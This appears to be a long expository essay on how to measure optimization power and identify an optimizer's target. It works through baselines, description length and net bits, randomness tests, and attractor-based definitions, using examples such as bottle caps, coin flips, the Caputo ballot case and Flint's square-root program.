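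*Optimisation Measures* shows that this is hard to avoid. It lists six reasonable-looking requirements for a measure based on utility. For example, the measure should be zero when expected utility doesn't change, and it shouldn't depend on the scale of the utilities. The only measures that meet all six are expected utility itself, with some choice of zero and unit.

Wentworth's equivalence doesn't reveal a target either, because the target is already in the model. When a commenter asked whether *m* represented an agent's beliefs, Wentworth replied that it specifies what the world is being optimized toward, and that there needn't be an agent. Another commenter gave the example of a wall built to have as many pigeonholes as possible, which takes longer to describe than a smooth one. Wentworth answered that one can choose a code in which smooth walls take even longer to describe. Such a code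 always exists, but choosing it requires knowing which walls the builder wants.

We can't identify a system's target by looking for the model that gives the shortest average description of its behaviour. That model is the distribution of the system's actual behaviour, since no other model gives a shorter average description of outcomes drawn from that distribution, so this method would assign every system the goal of behaving as it does.

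MacDermott noticed the same danger in a discussion with Altair. Suppose a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one. MacDermott thought it might make sense to express these frequencies as something like a utility function. Under Wentworth's formula, the large hole would be worth 1 unit more than the medium one and 3.32 more than the small one. But MacDermott added that defining a utility function from a system's typical behaviour and then measuring its optimization power against that function "gets a bit circular". The ratio ordering avoids this particular circularity, because a baseline can account for the sizes of the holes. If a ball landing at random would end up in the holes with the same frequencies, all the ratios would be 1 and the ordering would not rank any hole above another.

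The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference includes nearly the same construction. In a comment on Wentworth's post, MacDermott pointed out that Friston represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution, often by writing down a utility function and converting it with the same kind of formula. The modeller supplies the preferences in those cases too.

### Bottle caps and livers

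Even with an agreed baseline, a system can score highly for something nobody would call its goal. Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* criticizes definitions, including Yudkowsky's, on which a system optimizes something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or behaved randomly. His first example is the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill. If an open bottle had a 1 in 1,024 chance of staying full for a year, a cap that kept the water in would score 10 bits. Yet the cap is just a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimizing.

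Filan admits that this example isn't decisive against Yudkowsky, who could reply that "rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more simply than any account of it as an optimizer. His second example is meant to avoid that reply. Filan's liver is complicated, and without it he would be dead and earning nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. The liver is therefore very good at increasing his bank balance, compared with having no liver.

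One commenter suggested calling such things "downstream from an optimizer", since engineers designed the cap and evolution produced the liver. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then probably be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another suggestion was to look at the intermediate steps. The liver affects Filan's bank balance only by keeping him healthy, so health is a better candidate for its target. But the liver affects his health only through more specific chemical effects. To keep the target from becoming a list of everything the liver does, the same commenter proposed a penalty for complexity.

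Another reply is that real optimizers succeed in a wider range of circumstances. An ordinary cap stays on only if nobody unscrews it, whereas a superintelligent cap with its own manufacturing arms would stay on whatever people tried. This seems to explain better why the bottle cap isn't an optimizer, but it depends on what would happen if the surroundings changed, which a single baseline doesn't contain. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, bases a definition on such facts and presents it as a solution to Filan's cases. *Defining optimization*, a page from Dovetail's wiki, lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases for any definition. Filan thinks a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside a system, so that people could recognize an optimizer without running it.

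### A stronger player standing by

The bottle cap passes the test without being an optimizer. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the opposite case, an optimizer that fails the test. He borrows the structure from a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which a woman decides to shoot a man and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. She seems responsible even though she couldn't have done otherwise.

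In Filan's version, he is playing Go, trying hard to win and playing fairly well. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts playing very badly. Removing Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win. Suppose he wins 80% of the time and Shin would win 99%. The ratio is 0.81 for winning and 20 for losing, so the ratio ordering makes losing his target. Comparing him with a random player wouldn't help, because Shin would step in then too. An observer could also remove Shin from the baseline, but would first have to decide that Filan's goal was the one to measure.

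A commenter doubted that the example succeeds. If Filan cared only about his side winning, failing to hand over to Shin was a shortcoming. But if he wanted to win by himself, or to have fun, he may have been optimizing very well. The commenter recognized that this approach could justify any goal, and so required the goals to be simple. This requirement still doesn't address the fact that Filan doesn't know Shin is there.

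The commenter thought this ignorance was the harder problem, and gave the example of a woman who has spent her life in a room with one button. She likes paintings, and people outside have given her overwhelming evidence that the button creates them, but it actually destroys them. An observer who compared the results of pressing and not pressing the button would think she wants to destroy paintings. To infer her goal correctly, the observer has to consider all the worlds in which she might have seen that evidence and assign each a probability. In most of those worlds, the button works as promised. Using the same probabilities for every agent will make agents whose beliefs differ from them look foolish, while using the woman's own probabilities requires finding out what they are.

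### Does knowing a system better lower its score?

Garrett Baker, a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected to using probabilities at all. He argued that if optimization is measured by surprise, then the more you know about how an agent works, the less optimized its results count as. A programmer who wrote an optimization algorithm and knew what result it would reach would have to say that it wasn't optimizing.

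Altair answered that the measure uses what you would expect without an optimizer, not what you currently expect. The programmer isn't surprised when the algorithm works, but can still see how unlikely the answer would be without the algorithm. Another commenter used the tidying robot to reply to the same objection. The robot scores 11 bits because the room would be unlikely to become tidy without it, not because the builder doubts that it will work. If the builder became more confident that the room would stay untidy without the robot, and lowered the chance of a tidy room to 1 in 4,096, the score would rise to 12 bits.

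Baker wasn't persuaded, and another commenter explained why. Only one course of events actually happens, so the room without the robot is imaginary, and it is odd for an amount of optimization to depend on something imaginary. The reply was that you can run an experiment in which you set up the messy room and record what happens with the robot, then set up the same mess and record what happens without it.

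This answer works well for robots, but not for everything that Altair counts as optimization. The space probes that roll together on a foggy planet are surprising only to someone who doesn't know they are rolling to the bottom of a crater, and Altair accepts in the introductory draft that the more you assume you know about a system, the less surprising its outcomes will be. The builder can leave the robot out of the baseline because it is a separate object, but it isn't clear what to leave out in the crater example, where the landscape itself brings the probes together.

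In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), Abram Demski found the same difficulty in an example of Yudkowsky's. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. To measure the friend's optimization power, we imagine random turns as the baseline. With ten junctions, three choices at each and only one successful route, arriving would be worth nearly 16 bits. But this baseline doesn't match Yudkowsky's beliefs, because he expects to arrive whichever way they turn. To use it, he has to forget that his friend is trying to get there while keeping everything else he knows about cars and roads.

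Demski accepts that it is often clear how to forget an agent. But a general procedure would probably need an "agency detector", because you have to identify an agent's boundaries before you can forget it. Demski therefore regards the measure as a way to check an agent you have already found, not to find one.

Altair hopes to use description length to define optimization without depending on an observer, reasoning that an ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water whoever is looking. On this view, a system is being optimized when the description of its state gets shorter, although Altair was still working on the mathematics. The proposal would determine both the baseline and the target, but it would give every system the same target, a simpler state.

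### Finding the right default

One participant in the same discussion argued that working out the default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a measure of optimization ought to reflect that. It can if the baseline gives tacos a lower probability in the desert. But to set that probability, you need to know how hard it is to get a taco there, which is close to what you were trying to measure.

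An example from the comments on Wentworth's post shows the problem with a careless default. A wall has ten rows of ten cubbyholes. One person wants to put ten heavy rocks in the bottom row, and another wants to put them in the top row. If all arrangements are equally likely, each result is worth 44 bits, although filling the top row takes far more lifting. Wentworth answered that energy is limited and has other uses, so the calculation should include the rest of the world. A baseline that accounted for gravity would also give the two results different values, but constructing it requires knowing about gravity.

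A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that choosing some default was unavoidable. People who try to do without one end up with a measure equivalent to some choice of default, while pretending that it is objective. In some situations the choice is close to objective, such as when all outcomes are known to be equally possible.

That is probably the best anyone can do about the default, and it is often good enough. But discovering a target takes more than a default. If someone ran the experiment with the tidying robot a thousand times and everyone accepted the results, they would know exactly how much tidier, warmer and noisier the robot makes the room, and how quickly it wears out the carpet. They would still need other information to tell which of these effects it was built to produce.

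## Can an improbable outcome reveal the target behind it?

Anyone can invent a target that fits an outcome after seeing it. Yudkowsky and Altair both reply that an observer should compare a target's score with the length of its description. A target made to fit one random-looking string of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits, but it also takes about 30 bits to describe. "All heads" scores the same and takes far fewer bits to describe.

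### Shortening the message

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky uses the Minimum Message Length principle, a version of Occam's razor, to judge whether a system is worth treating as an optimizer. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of later events by more than the length of the statement itself. If it doesn't, we gain nothing by treating the system as an optimizer.

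Take the machine that always leaves its eight-state cube in the same state. Without any hypothesis, reporting each final state takes 3 bits, so ten runs take 30. Suppose it takes 6 bits to say that something always brings the cube to a single state, and 3 more to name the state. All ten results then follow, and the message shrinks from 30 bits to 9. After one run, the message would be longer with the hypothesis, at 9 bits instead of 3, and the two lengths are equal after three runs.

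Some of the evidence goes toward showing that an optimizer exists, some toward identifying its target, and some toward estimating its power. Yudkowsky calls whatever the hypothesis explains beyond that an "epistemic profit".

### Twenty heads in a row

*Draft: Detecting optimization* reaches a similar answer through Bayes' theorem. To compare two hypotheses, you start with the odds between them before the evidence and multiply by how much more probable one of them makes the evidence than the other does. Altair doesn't recall ever seeing an unfair coin, so a coin that always lands heads should start with a low prior probability. Suppose it is one in a thousand. Then 20 heads come up in a row. The always-heads coin makes this certain, while a fair coin does it once in 1,048,576 tries. The odds move from about 1,000 to 1 against the always-heads coin to about 1,050 to 1 in its favour. (Ten heads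 would have brought the two hypotheses roughly level.)

If the 20 flips look random instead, someone can still postulate a coin made to produce exactly that string, which makes the result just as certain. Altair answers that the prior probability of such a coin is small enough to cancel the gain. The cancellation is exact if we assume, generously, that one coin in a thousand is rigged to produce a fixed string and that all strings are equally common among these coins. The coin for this string then has a prior of about one in a billion. The evidence multiplies its odds by 1,048,576, which brings them to about one in a thousand, the same as the odds before the flips that the coin was rigged at all.

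A run of all heads differs from an equally improbable jumble because a coin that always lands heads is much more plausible than a coin made to produce that particular jumble. Pierre-Simon Laplace made this point two centuries ago, in a passage that Vitányi's *Randomness* quotes. In his example, letters on a table spell "Constantinople". Chance would produce this arrangement as often as any other, but because the word is in use, it is far more likely that a person arranged the letters. Laplace adds that if no language had the word, we wouldn't suspect any particular cause.

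Altair suggests using all computer programs as the hypotheses and giving shorter programs higher priors. Kirchherr, Li and Vitányi (1997), in *The Miraculous Universal Distribution*, derive a rule from this. If a string of *n* bits has a cause that takes *m* bits to describe, it is about 2<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> times more likely to have come from that cause than from fair coin flips. In their example, a street hustler's coin alternates between tails and heads for 20 flips. If "keep alternating" takes 8 bits to describe, that explanation is about 4,000 times more likely than a fair coin.

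### Net bits

To state the reply exactly, take a target *T* in the form of a set of outcomes. Let *P(T)* be its baseline probability and *K(T)* its description length. If the observed outcome is in *T*, the target's *net bits* are

$$\mathrm{net}(T) = -\log_2 P(T) - K(T)$$

The first term is the ordinary optimization power, and the second subtracts the cost of saying what the target is.

One technical condition matters. The programs that describe targets must form a prefix-free language, which means that no program is the beginning of another. Imagine writing a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The chance of writing one particular program of length *L* is 2<sup>−*L*</sup>. A series of flips can spell out at most one complete program before it stops, so these chances can't add up to more than 1. This is Kraft's inequality:

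$$\sum_T 2^{-K(T)} \le 1$$

Now suppose that the baseline is correct and nothing is optimizing. **The chance that any target at all earns *k* or more net bits is at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.**

To prove this, take a target that would earn at least *k* net bits if the outcome fell in it. Its ordinary score must be at least *k* + *K(T)*, so its baseline probability is at most 2<sup>−*k*−*K(T)*</sup>. The chance that the outcome falls in at least one such target is no greater than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Kraft's inequality then limits the sum:

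$$\Pr(\text{some target earns} \ge k) \;\le\; \sum_T 2^{-k-K(T)} \;=\; 2^{-k}\sum_T 2^{-K(T)} \;\le\; 2^{-k}$$

The same proof works for full orderings, because the chance of scoring *k* + *K* bits on any one ordering is at most 2<sup>−*k*−*K*</sup>.

Suppose a coin lands heads 30 times in a row. The target "all heads" scores 30 bits, and if describing it takes 5 bits, its net score is 25. If the coin is fair, the chance that at least one target nets at least 25 bits is at most one in 33,554,432.

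A typical string of 30 flips nets about zero, because it scores 30 bits but quoting it in full takes 30 bits, plus a few to mark it as a quotation. Few long strings have a much shorter description, since Martin-Löf showed that the overwhelming majority have close to the maximum complexity. Looser targets don't help either, since "the first flip is heads" scores 1 bit and takes more than 1 bit to state.

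The slides for *Lecture 6. Prefix Complexity K* present the same sum as a bet. Bob has flipped 100 heads in a row at a crooked casino. Alice offers him a dollar to play again and asks for 2<sup>100−*K(x)*</sup> dollars, where *x* is the next series of 100 flips. If the coin is fair, she wins less on average than the dollar she paid, so Bob has no grounds to refuse. If he cheats and flips another 100 heads, he owes her about 10<sup>28</sup> dollars. The exponent is the exact string's net bits, and Alice didn't have to say in advance which pattern she expected.

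In a real case that newspapers reported in 1985, Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat and the clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, drew lots to decide which party got the top line on the ballot, and Democrats got it 40 times out of 41. If both parties had an equal chance each time, the probability of Democrats missing the top line at most once was 42 in 2<sup>41</sup>, or 35.6 bits. Even if describing the target as "at most one miss for the clerk's party" takes 12 bits, 23.6 bits remain. Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, use the case to argue that a target can be independent of the outcome even if nobody names it until afterwards. Some descriptions are so short that someone could naturally have written them beforehand.

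Shen (2009) explains in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* why a pattern noticed only after an experiment can still count as evidence against chance. Suppose a thousand coin flips look random until somebody notices that every third one alternates between heads and tails. Most people would stop believing that the coin is fair, even though nobody had thought of this pattern beforehand. Shen combines all the simple, improbable events into one big event. Since there are few simple descriptions, the big event is still improbable, and we can treat it as specified before the experiment.

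So description length removes the circularity when the question is whether chance explains the outcome. An observer can search every possible target after seeing the result, choose the best, and still know how rarely chance would have done as well. But the observer has to fix the baseline and the language beforehand. According to *A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis* (2018), any code will do if you choose it before seeing the data.

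### One test that contains all the others

Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before anyone measured optimization. They had many tests for randomness, and a sequence could pass some and fail others. The digits of π pass the usual statistical tests, even though a short program can generate them.

Vitányi describes Per Martin-Löf's general definition of a test. A test gives every string a score, and under the assumed distribution the chance of scoring *m* or more must be at most 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. A program must also be able to list the strings that reach each score. One of Vitányi's tests counts the 1s in a string's odd positions before the first 0 in an odd position, so 10100 scores 2 and 11111 scores 3.

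A universal test scores every string at least as high as any other test does, minus a constant that depends on the other test but not on the string. For fair coin flips, one universal test is *n* − *C(x|n)* − 1, where *n* is the length of the string *x* and *C(x|n)* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *n*. This score is roughly the number of bits by which the string can be compressed.

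Optimization power under a fixed computable ordering is also a Martin-Löf test, because the chance of scoring *m* bits or more is at most 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, as the definition requires. The universal test therefore detects optimization toward any computable ordering, losing roughly as many bits as it takes to describe the ordering. This supports a claim that Altair had made but not yet written up, that Kolmogorov complexity covers all computable optimization criteria at once.

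The claim needs a suitable baseline, though. Shen imagines a factory that sells well-shuffled packs of cards to casinos and rejects the badly shuffled ones. The factory plainly has a target, but shuffling a new, ordered pack makes its description longer. If all arrangements are equally likely by default, nearly every pack is well shuffled and the factory gets no credit for optimization. It scores well only if the baseline is what would have happened to the packs without it.

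### What would an optimizer have done?

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* thought Yudkowsky was repeating a well-known mistake about *p*-values. The measure gives the chance of a result at least this good, but evidence for an optimizer depends on how probable the actual result is with an optimizer compared with how probable it is without one. In the commenter's example, every optimizer exerts at least 100 bits, so an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer. Net bits have the same problem. An outcome with 10 net bits is rare under the baseline, but if an optimizer would never have produced it, the baseline is still the better explanation.

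The commenter suggested that the measure might work if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits. Suppose it is equally likely to score in any of the 100 one-bit intervals from 0 to 100, on an ordering with very many outcomes. Chance scores between 10 and 11 bits about once in 2,048 tries, and the optimizer does so once in 100, so this outcome favours the optimizer by about 20 to 1, far less than the 1,000 to 1 or so that 10 bits would imply. A score between 5 and 6 bits slightly favours chance. Spreading the hypothesis over 100 possible levels of power uses up log<sub>2</sub> 100, or 6.6 bits, of evidence. This is one of the deductions Yudkowsky listed when he said that some evidence must go toward inferring an optimizer's power.

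The formula for net bits does not account for this. In effect, it compares chance with an optimizer that always hits the target and has no preference among the outcomes inside it. If *T* has a baseline probability of 1/1,024, such an optimizer makes each outcome in *T* 1,024 times likelier than chance does. Subtracting *K(T)* then gives the target a prior of 2<sup>−*K(T)*</sup>. This comparison is fair for an always-heads coin but misleading for an optimizer that should have done much better than the observed outcome.

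Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design*, raise the same objection against William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design. Someone using Dembski's "explanatory filter" first tries to explain an event by a regularity, then by chance, and attributes it to design if both fail. The filter takes no account of how probable the event would be if there had been a designer. In the Caputo case, we would expect Democrats on top in all or nearly all the elections if his politics decided the order, and that is what happened. Fitelson and colleagues conclude that the comparison with chance favours cheating, whatever language anyone uses to describe the result.

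Metanexus' *Another Way to Detect Design?* replies that people who compare likelihoods must still choose which event to compare, such as "at least 40 Democrats" rather than the exact sequence. The reply has some merit, since someone who had never heard of party loyalty might not think of grouping the results that way. But this matters only for finding the rival hypothesis. Once both hypotheses give a probability to the exact sequence, we can compare them directly without grouping any results.

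### Regularities without purposes

After 30 heads, an observer can be very confident that the coin isn't fair. But Yudkowsky warns against saying that the coin wants to land heads, because you can just say that it always lands heads, which is shorter and leads to the same predictions.

Salt forms cubes by itself, but a baseline that placed atoms at random would give a perfect cube of salt an astronomical number of net bits, because a cubic lattice is very easy to describe. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), one reader compares the cube with a single salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron. Both shapes are simple, but only the dodecahedron suggests that somebody made it, because salt doesn't grow that way. A baseline that includes crystal growth would give the cube almost no bits and the dodecahedron a great many.

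Recognizing what nature does by itself can be hard. Wolfram notes in *A New Kind of Science* that it can take specific knowledge to see that a regular crystal isn't a cut artifact, and that people sometimes mistake lens-shaped clouds for UFOs. Even after an observer adds every known regularity to the baseline, an outcome that is still improbable may be an artifact or the result of a regularity nobody has discovered yet.

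Even when people are clearly involved, rejecting chance doesn't show what they were trying to do. Fitelson and colleagues mention that Caputo could have used a roulette wheel on which only 00 stood for the Republicans, with honest intentions. That is hard to believe only because of what we know about clerks and elections. Gurevich and Passmore discuss a pool of 50 prospective jurors, drawn from a million people, that includes seven of the roughly 100 members of a Facebook group about the case. The expected number of members in the pool is 0.005. Somebody or something interfered with the draw, but Gurevich and Passmore don't claim to know who, or whether several people acted together.

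Yudkowsky therefore also requires that describing a system as an optimizer work better than any description that doesn't mention optimization. He thinks this happens when we can disturb a system so much that we can't predict its steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. If you jam one face of the cube, the machine may solve it by a route you have never seen. A mechanical description would need a separate entry for each obstacle, whereas "it gets the cube to this state" stays the same length. Calling an always-heads coin an optimizer doesn't shorten its description in this way.

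He says this standard depends on the observer's knowledge, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being as a mechanism and would have no need to talk about human wants. To avoid relying on an observer, *Optimization, speculations on the X and only X problem* proposes comparing two fixed sets of hypotheses. One contains optimizers with simple utility functions, and the other contains all programs, again weighted by simplicity. A program that prints only 0s or only 1s forever is easy to describe without a goal, so it is classed as a non-optimizer. But some programs are optimizers, and some optimizers have the goal of imitating a given program, so each set contains a copy of the other with reduced weight. As a result, no amount of evidence can push the odds past a certain limit in either direction.

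### Several targets can tie

The 30 heads belong to many sets besides "all heads". With plausible description lengths, four of them compare as follows.

| Target | Outcomes in it | Bits | Description length | Net bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| All flips the same | 2 | 29 | 4 | 25 |
| First 20 flips heads | 1,024 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Never two tails in a row | 2,178,309 | 8.9 | 7 | 1.9 |

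The first two tie, although one allows 30 tails and the other doesn't. A one-bit change in either description would break the tie, and the choice of language could easily make that much difference.

There is also a tie that no choice of language removes. Suppose 30 flips give a jumble with 26 heads. The target "at least 25 heads" contains 174,437 strings and scores 12.6 bits. With a 7-bit description, it nets 5.6. Now consider the after-the-fact target that contains only the exact string. We can describe it by its place in the list, as for example the 98,231st string with at least 25 heads. The rule takes 7 bits and the place takes 17.4, so the description comes to 24.4 bits and the target nets 5.6 as well. (This ignores a few bits for joining the two parts.)

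The same method works for any target set that contains the outcome. We can describe the outcome exactly by describing the set and giving the outcome's place in it, so an exact description never needs to be longer than those two parts combined. The length added by giving the place cancels the score gained by narrowing the target to that one outcome. Subtracting description length therefore keeps a target chosen after the fact from scoring higher than all the others, but it can still tie with the best of them. An observer can sensibly choose the tied target with the shortest description, but that rule doesn't follow from the net bits.

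Repeated runs usually distinguish between the candidate targets. If the next 30 flips give a different sequence with 27 heads, they miss the exact string from the first run but again meet the target "at least 25 heads". When "all heads" is one of the tied candidates, a single run of 30 tails would rule it out.

With repeated runs, description length also corrects the earlier mistake of favouring rankings that are too fine. In the example of a process that makes three coins match, adding a preference for HHH over TTT raised the average score from 2 bits to 2.5 because we scored each run separately. If we treat a long series of runs as one outcome, "every run matches" scores 2 bits per run. With "and the more HHH, the better" added, about half of the fully matching series are at least as good as a balanced one. The addition therefore raises the balanced series' score by only about 1 bit, however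 long the series is, and describing the extra preference takes more bits than that.

As with the cube, if the process always achieves its first choice, seeing more such outcomes doesn't reveal what it would rank second. After 30 heads, "more heads is better" and "all heads, everything else tied" both score 30 bits. Either phrase may be shorter, depending on the language used, but their lengths don't affect what the process would do.

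### Which language?

Some numbers with a thousand binary digits, such as 2<sup>1000</sup>, take only a few symbols to write, while others seem to need all thousand digits. Li and Vitányi (2008), in *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, point out that this appears to depend on which objects the chosen method of description can express briefly. Changing the description language shifts a description's length by at most a constant, but a constant of 25 bits could cancel the entire saving from describing 30 coin flips as "all heads".

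The bound on chance still holds, because it applies to any prefix-free language. Someone could design a language in which a one-bit program prints one particular jumble of 30 flips. If that jumble then comes up, it nets 29 bits and is astonishing for the same reason as the string in the sealed envelope. Designing the language after the flips would remove the surprise, just as copying the string into the envelope afterwards would.

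For some statistical models, there is a less arbitrary choice. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains a refined method that measures how many distinguishable patterns a model can fit. It cites an experiment with two formulas for how bright a light seems, each with two adjustable numbers. When researchers generated small samples from one formula, the other fitted them better in 67% of trials because it was more flexible. The refined method penalizes this extra flexibility, even though both formulas have the same number of adjustable numbers. But it works for families of models that someone has already written down, and a search for an unknown target has no such family.

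Gurevich and Passmore object to Kolmogorov complexity on the more practical ground that a universal computer has no built-in information about the case. They imagine that John runs a state lottery with 10 million tickets and that his wife Donna, who holds three, wins. Her win has an improbability of 21.7 bits, but picking her out of 4 million ticket owners takes about 22 bits, so no surplus remains, just as with a stranger who holds three tickets. They suggest using a small logical language with a name for John and terms for his close relatives and close friends. If these people hold 60 tickets between them, "someone close to John won" has an improbability of 17.3 bits and takes only a few symbols to say.

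This works well, but most of the suspicion comes from the choice of vocabulary. The paper includes as relevant background that some lottery organizers have been known to cheat, and it describes John as a family man with a few close friends. It also recommends keeping the language small, since a rich one would give short descriptions to too many innocent winners. Nobody would know which words to include for an alien machine.

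Description length is also uncomputable, but compression software can estimate it, and the estimate is never too low. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation Using a Reusable Code-Based Block Decomposition* (2026) is part of continuing work on better estimates. An overestimate makes the net bits too low, so it never leads an observer to reject chance on false grounds, but it can lead the observer to miss a pattern. Ordinary compression software would find no pattern in the binary digits of π. Shen gives an extreme case, a pseudorandom generator that expands a seed of 1,000 bits into 10 billion. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no quick test can tell its output from coin flips without the seed.

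### Goals that take a long time to describe

A person might want one particular jumbled sequence of 30 coin flips, perhaps because it is a password. If they get it on the first attempt, they have steered the coins just as successfully as someone who wanted 30 heads and got them. But the jumbled sequence has a net score of zero, and an observer who doesn't know the target will attribute it to chance.

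The observer has a better chance if the jumble turns up again. The second time, the observer can describe it as "the same as before", which takes only a few bits and scores 30. Shen similarly allows for strings that match something already known, by measuring description length relative to all the information available before the experiment. A copy of the password in a drawer would help just as much. An observer can therefore detect a complicated goal if it lasts or is recorded somewhere, but not if a system pursues it only once and no record of it exists.

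Altair gives a reason to think that goals with very long descriptions are rare. If an optimizing process contains a representation of its ordering, that representation must be much smaller than the state of the whole system, because the process is only one part of the system. This rules out goals as complicated as the world, but a memory stick can hold billions of bits, so a goal could still be far too long for an observer to work out from a handful of outcomes.

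In *Recognizing Intelligence*, Yudkowsky accepts that some such limit is unavoidable. As with the superconducting cables, he could recognize an alien machine full of meshing metal gears as designed even if he didn't know its purpose. Gears transmit force well whatever the force is for, and hard metal is useful to anyone whose goals last long enough to make a durable machine worth building. Both inferences assume that the aliens' goals have some order. An observer who sees the aliens make cheesecake in many places and at many times will conclude that they like cheesecake, but only because the observer already considers a lasting taste for cheesecake more likely than a new random goal at every moment. Without any such expectation, Yudkowsky argues, the dust on a desk would look as designed as the machine.

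## Can the target be defined as the states a system settles into?

The target of the machine that solves an eight-state cube is fairly clear, because the cube ends up in the same state however you scramble it, even if you interfere halfway through. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint uses this kind of evidence to define an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move into a small set of states from anywhere in a larger set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The small set is the target, and the larger one is its *basin of attraction*. Mathematicians who study how systems change over time call such a target an *attractor*.

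Flint's first example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly moves it slightly downhill on the function (*x*<sup>2</sup> − 2)<sup>2</sup>, which is lowest where *x*<sup>2</sup> = 2. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if you did that.

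You can find this out without knowing what the program is for, by trying different starting guesses and writing down where it stops. You may also learn something the programmer didn't intend. The function is just as low at −1.414, so if you change the guess to −1, the program settles on the negative root. With the step size in Flint's code, a guess of 30 makes the program overshoot further and further until the numbers are too big for the computer.

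Defining the target as the states a system settles into seems to escape the circularity, because the target comes from the system's own behaviour rather than an assumed preference. Unlike a target invented after seeing the outcome, an attractor can't be found for every system. A marble on a flat, sticky tray stays wherever you put it. Whichever set of places you call the target, the marble ends up there only if it started there, so the basin (the set of starting points that lead to the target) is never larger than the target. In a bowl, the marble rolls to the middle from any starting point, and you can test this by dropping it somewhere new.

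Flint also avoids having to say which part of a system does the optimizing. In another example, a sealed chamber contains builders, food, materials and a blueprint. If you sneak in at night and remove a wall, the builders put it back the next day. The chamber as a whole moves toward a finished house. (Filan's Go player is less of a problem on this view, since the board, Filan and the master standing behind him still move toward a win if Filan vanishes.)

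### How many bits is a basin worth?

Flint requires the target to be small compared with the basin, but doesn't put a number on it. We can do that with the usual logarithm. If *w* is the total weight of a set of states, *B* the basin and *T* the target, then

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{w(B)}{w(T)}$$

This is the optimization power of reaching *T* when the baseline spreads the system over the basin according to those weights.

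Suppose a bowl is divided into 1,024 squares of equal weight, and a marble always ends up on one of the four squares in the middle. The basin is 256 times as large as the target, so the bowl scores 8 bits. But those four squares are also part of the middle 16, and if we call those 16 the target, the same bowl scores 6 bits.

| Set called the target | Squares | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 4 | 4 | 8 |
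| Middle 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Middle 64 | 64 | 4 |
| Middle 256 | 256 | 2 |
| Whole bowl | 1,024 | 0 |

The marble settles in every one of these sets. We could always choose the smallest, which would give the same answer to everyone who described the bowl the same way, but it may not be the set anyone wanted. Someone who uses the bowl to keep marbles off the floor, for example, would be happy with any of the 1,024 squares.

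Choosing the smallest set doesn't determine how many targets there are, either. Suppose marbles from each quarter of the bowl always end up on a different one of the four middle squares. We could then describe four separate systems, each with a basin of 256 squares and a target of one square. Each also scores 8 bits.

The score also depends on the weights. If people usually drop marbles near the middle, we might give the four middle squares half the total weight, and the score would fall from 8 bits to 1.

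### Which details belong in the description?

Flint uses a billiard table as an example of a system that isn't optimizing. If you move one ball while they are all bouncing around, they come to rest in a different arrangement, so they don't tend toward any particular one. Their final positions do vary, but the balls always come to rest however you disturb them, and "all the balls are still" is a tiny part of the possible states if we include speeds. With ten balls and eight equally weighted speeds for each, reaching that state counts as 30 bits of optimization. Flint includes velocity among the things you can disturb when he discusses a ball in a valley. By the same standard, the billiard table seems to be an optimizing system whose target is stillness.

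Adding detail can also make an attractor disappear. By Liouville's theorem in classical mechanics, a set of states may stretch in some directions and shrink in others as a closed system evolves, but its total volume never changes. So if every state in a basin ends up in a target, the target must have at least the volume of the basin. When a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl, the target looks small only because we ignore the bowl's molecules. The marble warms the bowl slightly as it slows down, and marbles from different starting points leave the molecules moving in different ways.

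This is awkward for Flint, who wants to analyse complete physical systems, including the atoms of the computer that runs the square root program. He notes that some systems settle along certain dimensions and not others. In a closed classical system, a small target can only be defined along some of the dimensions, and the observer has to choose which ones.

The observer also has to choose which disturbances to consider. A ball in a valley returns to the bottom after a push, but not after someone turns it into a cube. A critical review of Flint's essay argues that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system obviously still reaches its target as long as nothing pushes it out of the basin. This seems right, but the observer still has to decide whether the ball's shape is part of the state, in which case cubes lie outside the basin, or a fixed condition, in which case we ignore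 cubes.

The choice of time matters as well. Flint points out that the builders' chamber will eventually run out of power and decay into a uniform gas, so strictly speaking nothing stays in its target forever. He suggests either supplying power from outside or asking where the system tends to be up to some time *T*. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* similarly notes that optimization can only be temporary in an ergodic system, because the system's paths eventually spread out over all the possible states.

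But different times give different targets. The chamber may contain a house after a year and a ruin after several centuries. Flint says that a satellite isn't an optimizing system, because if you nudge it, it stays in its new orbit. That is correct over a few days, but over decades thin air slows a satellite in low orbit, and it burns up in the atmosphere despite almost any small nudge. Anyone who picks the time at which a tree reaches its full height has already decided that the target is the tree rather than the rotting log.

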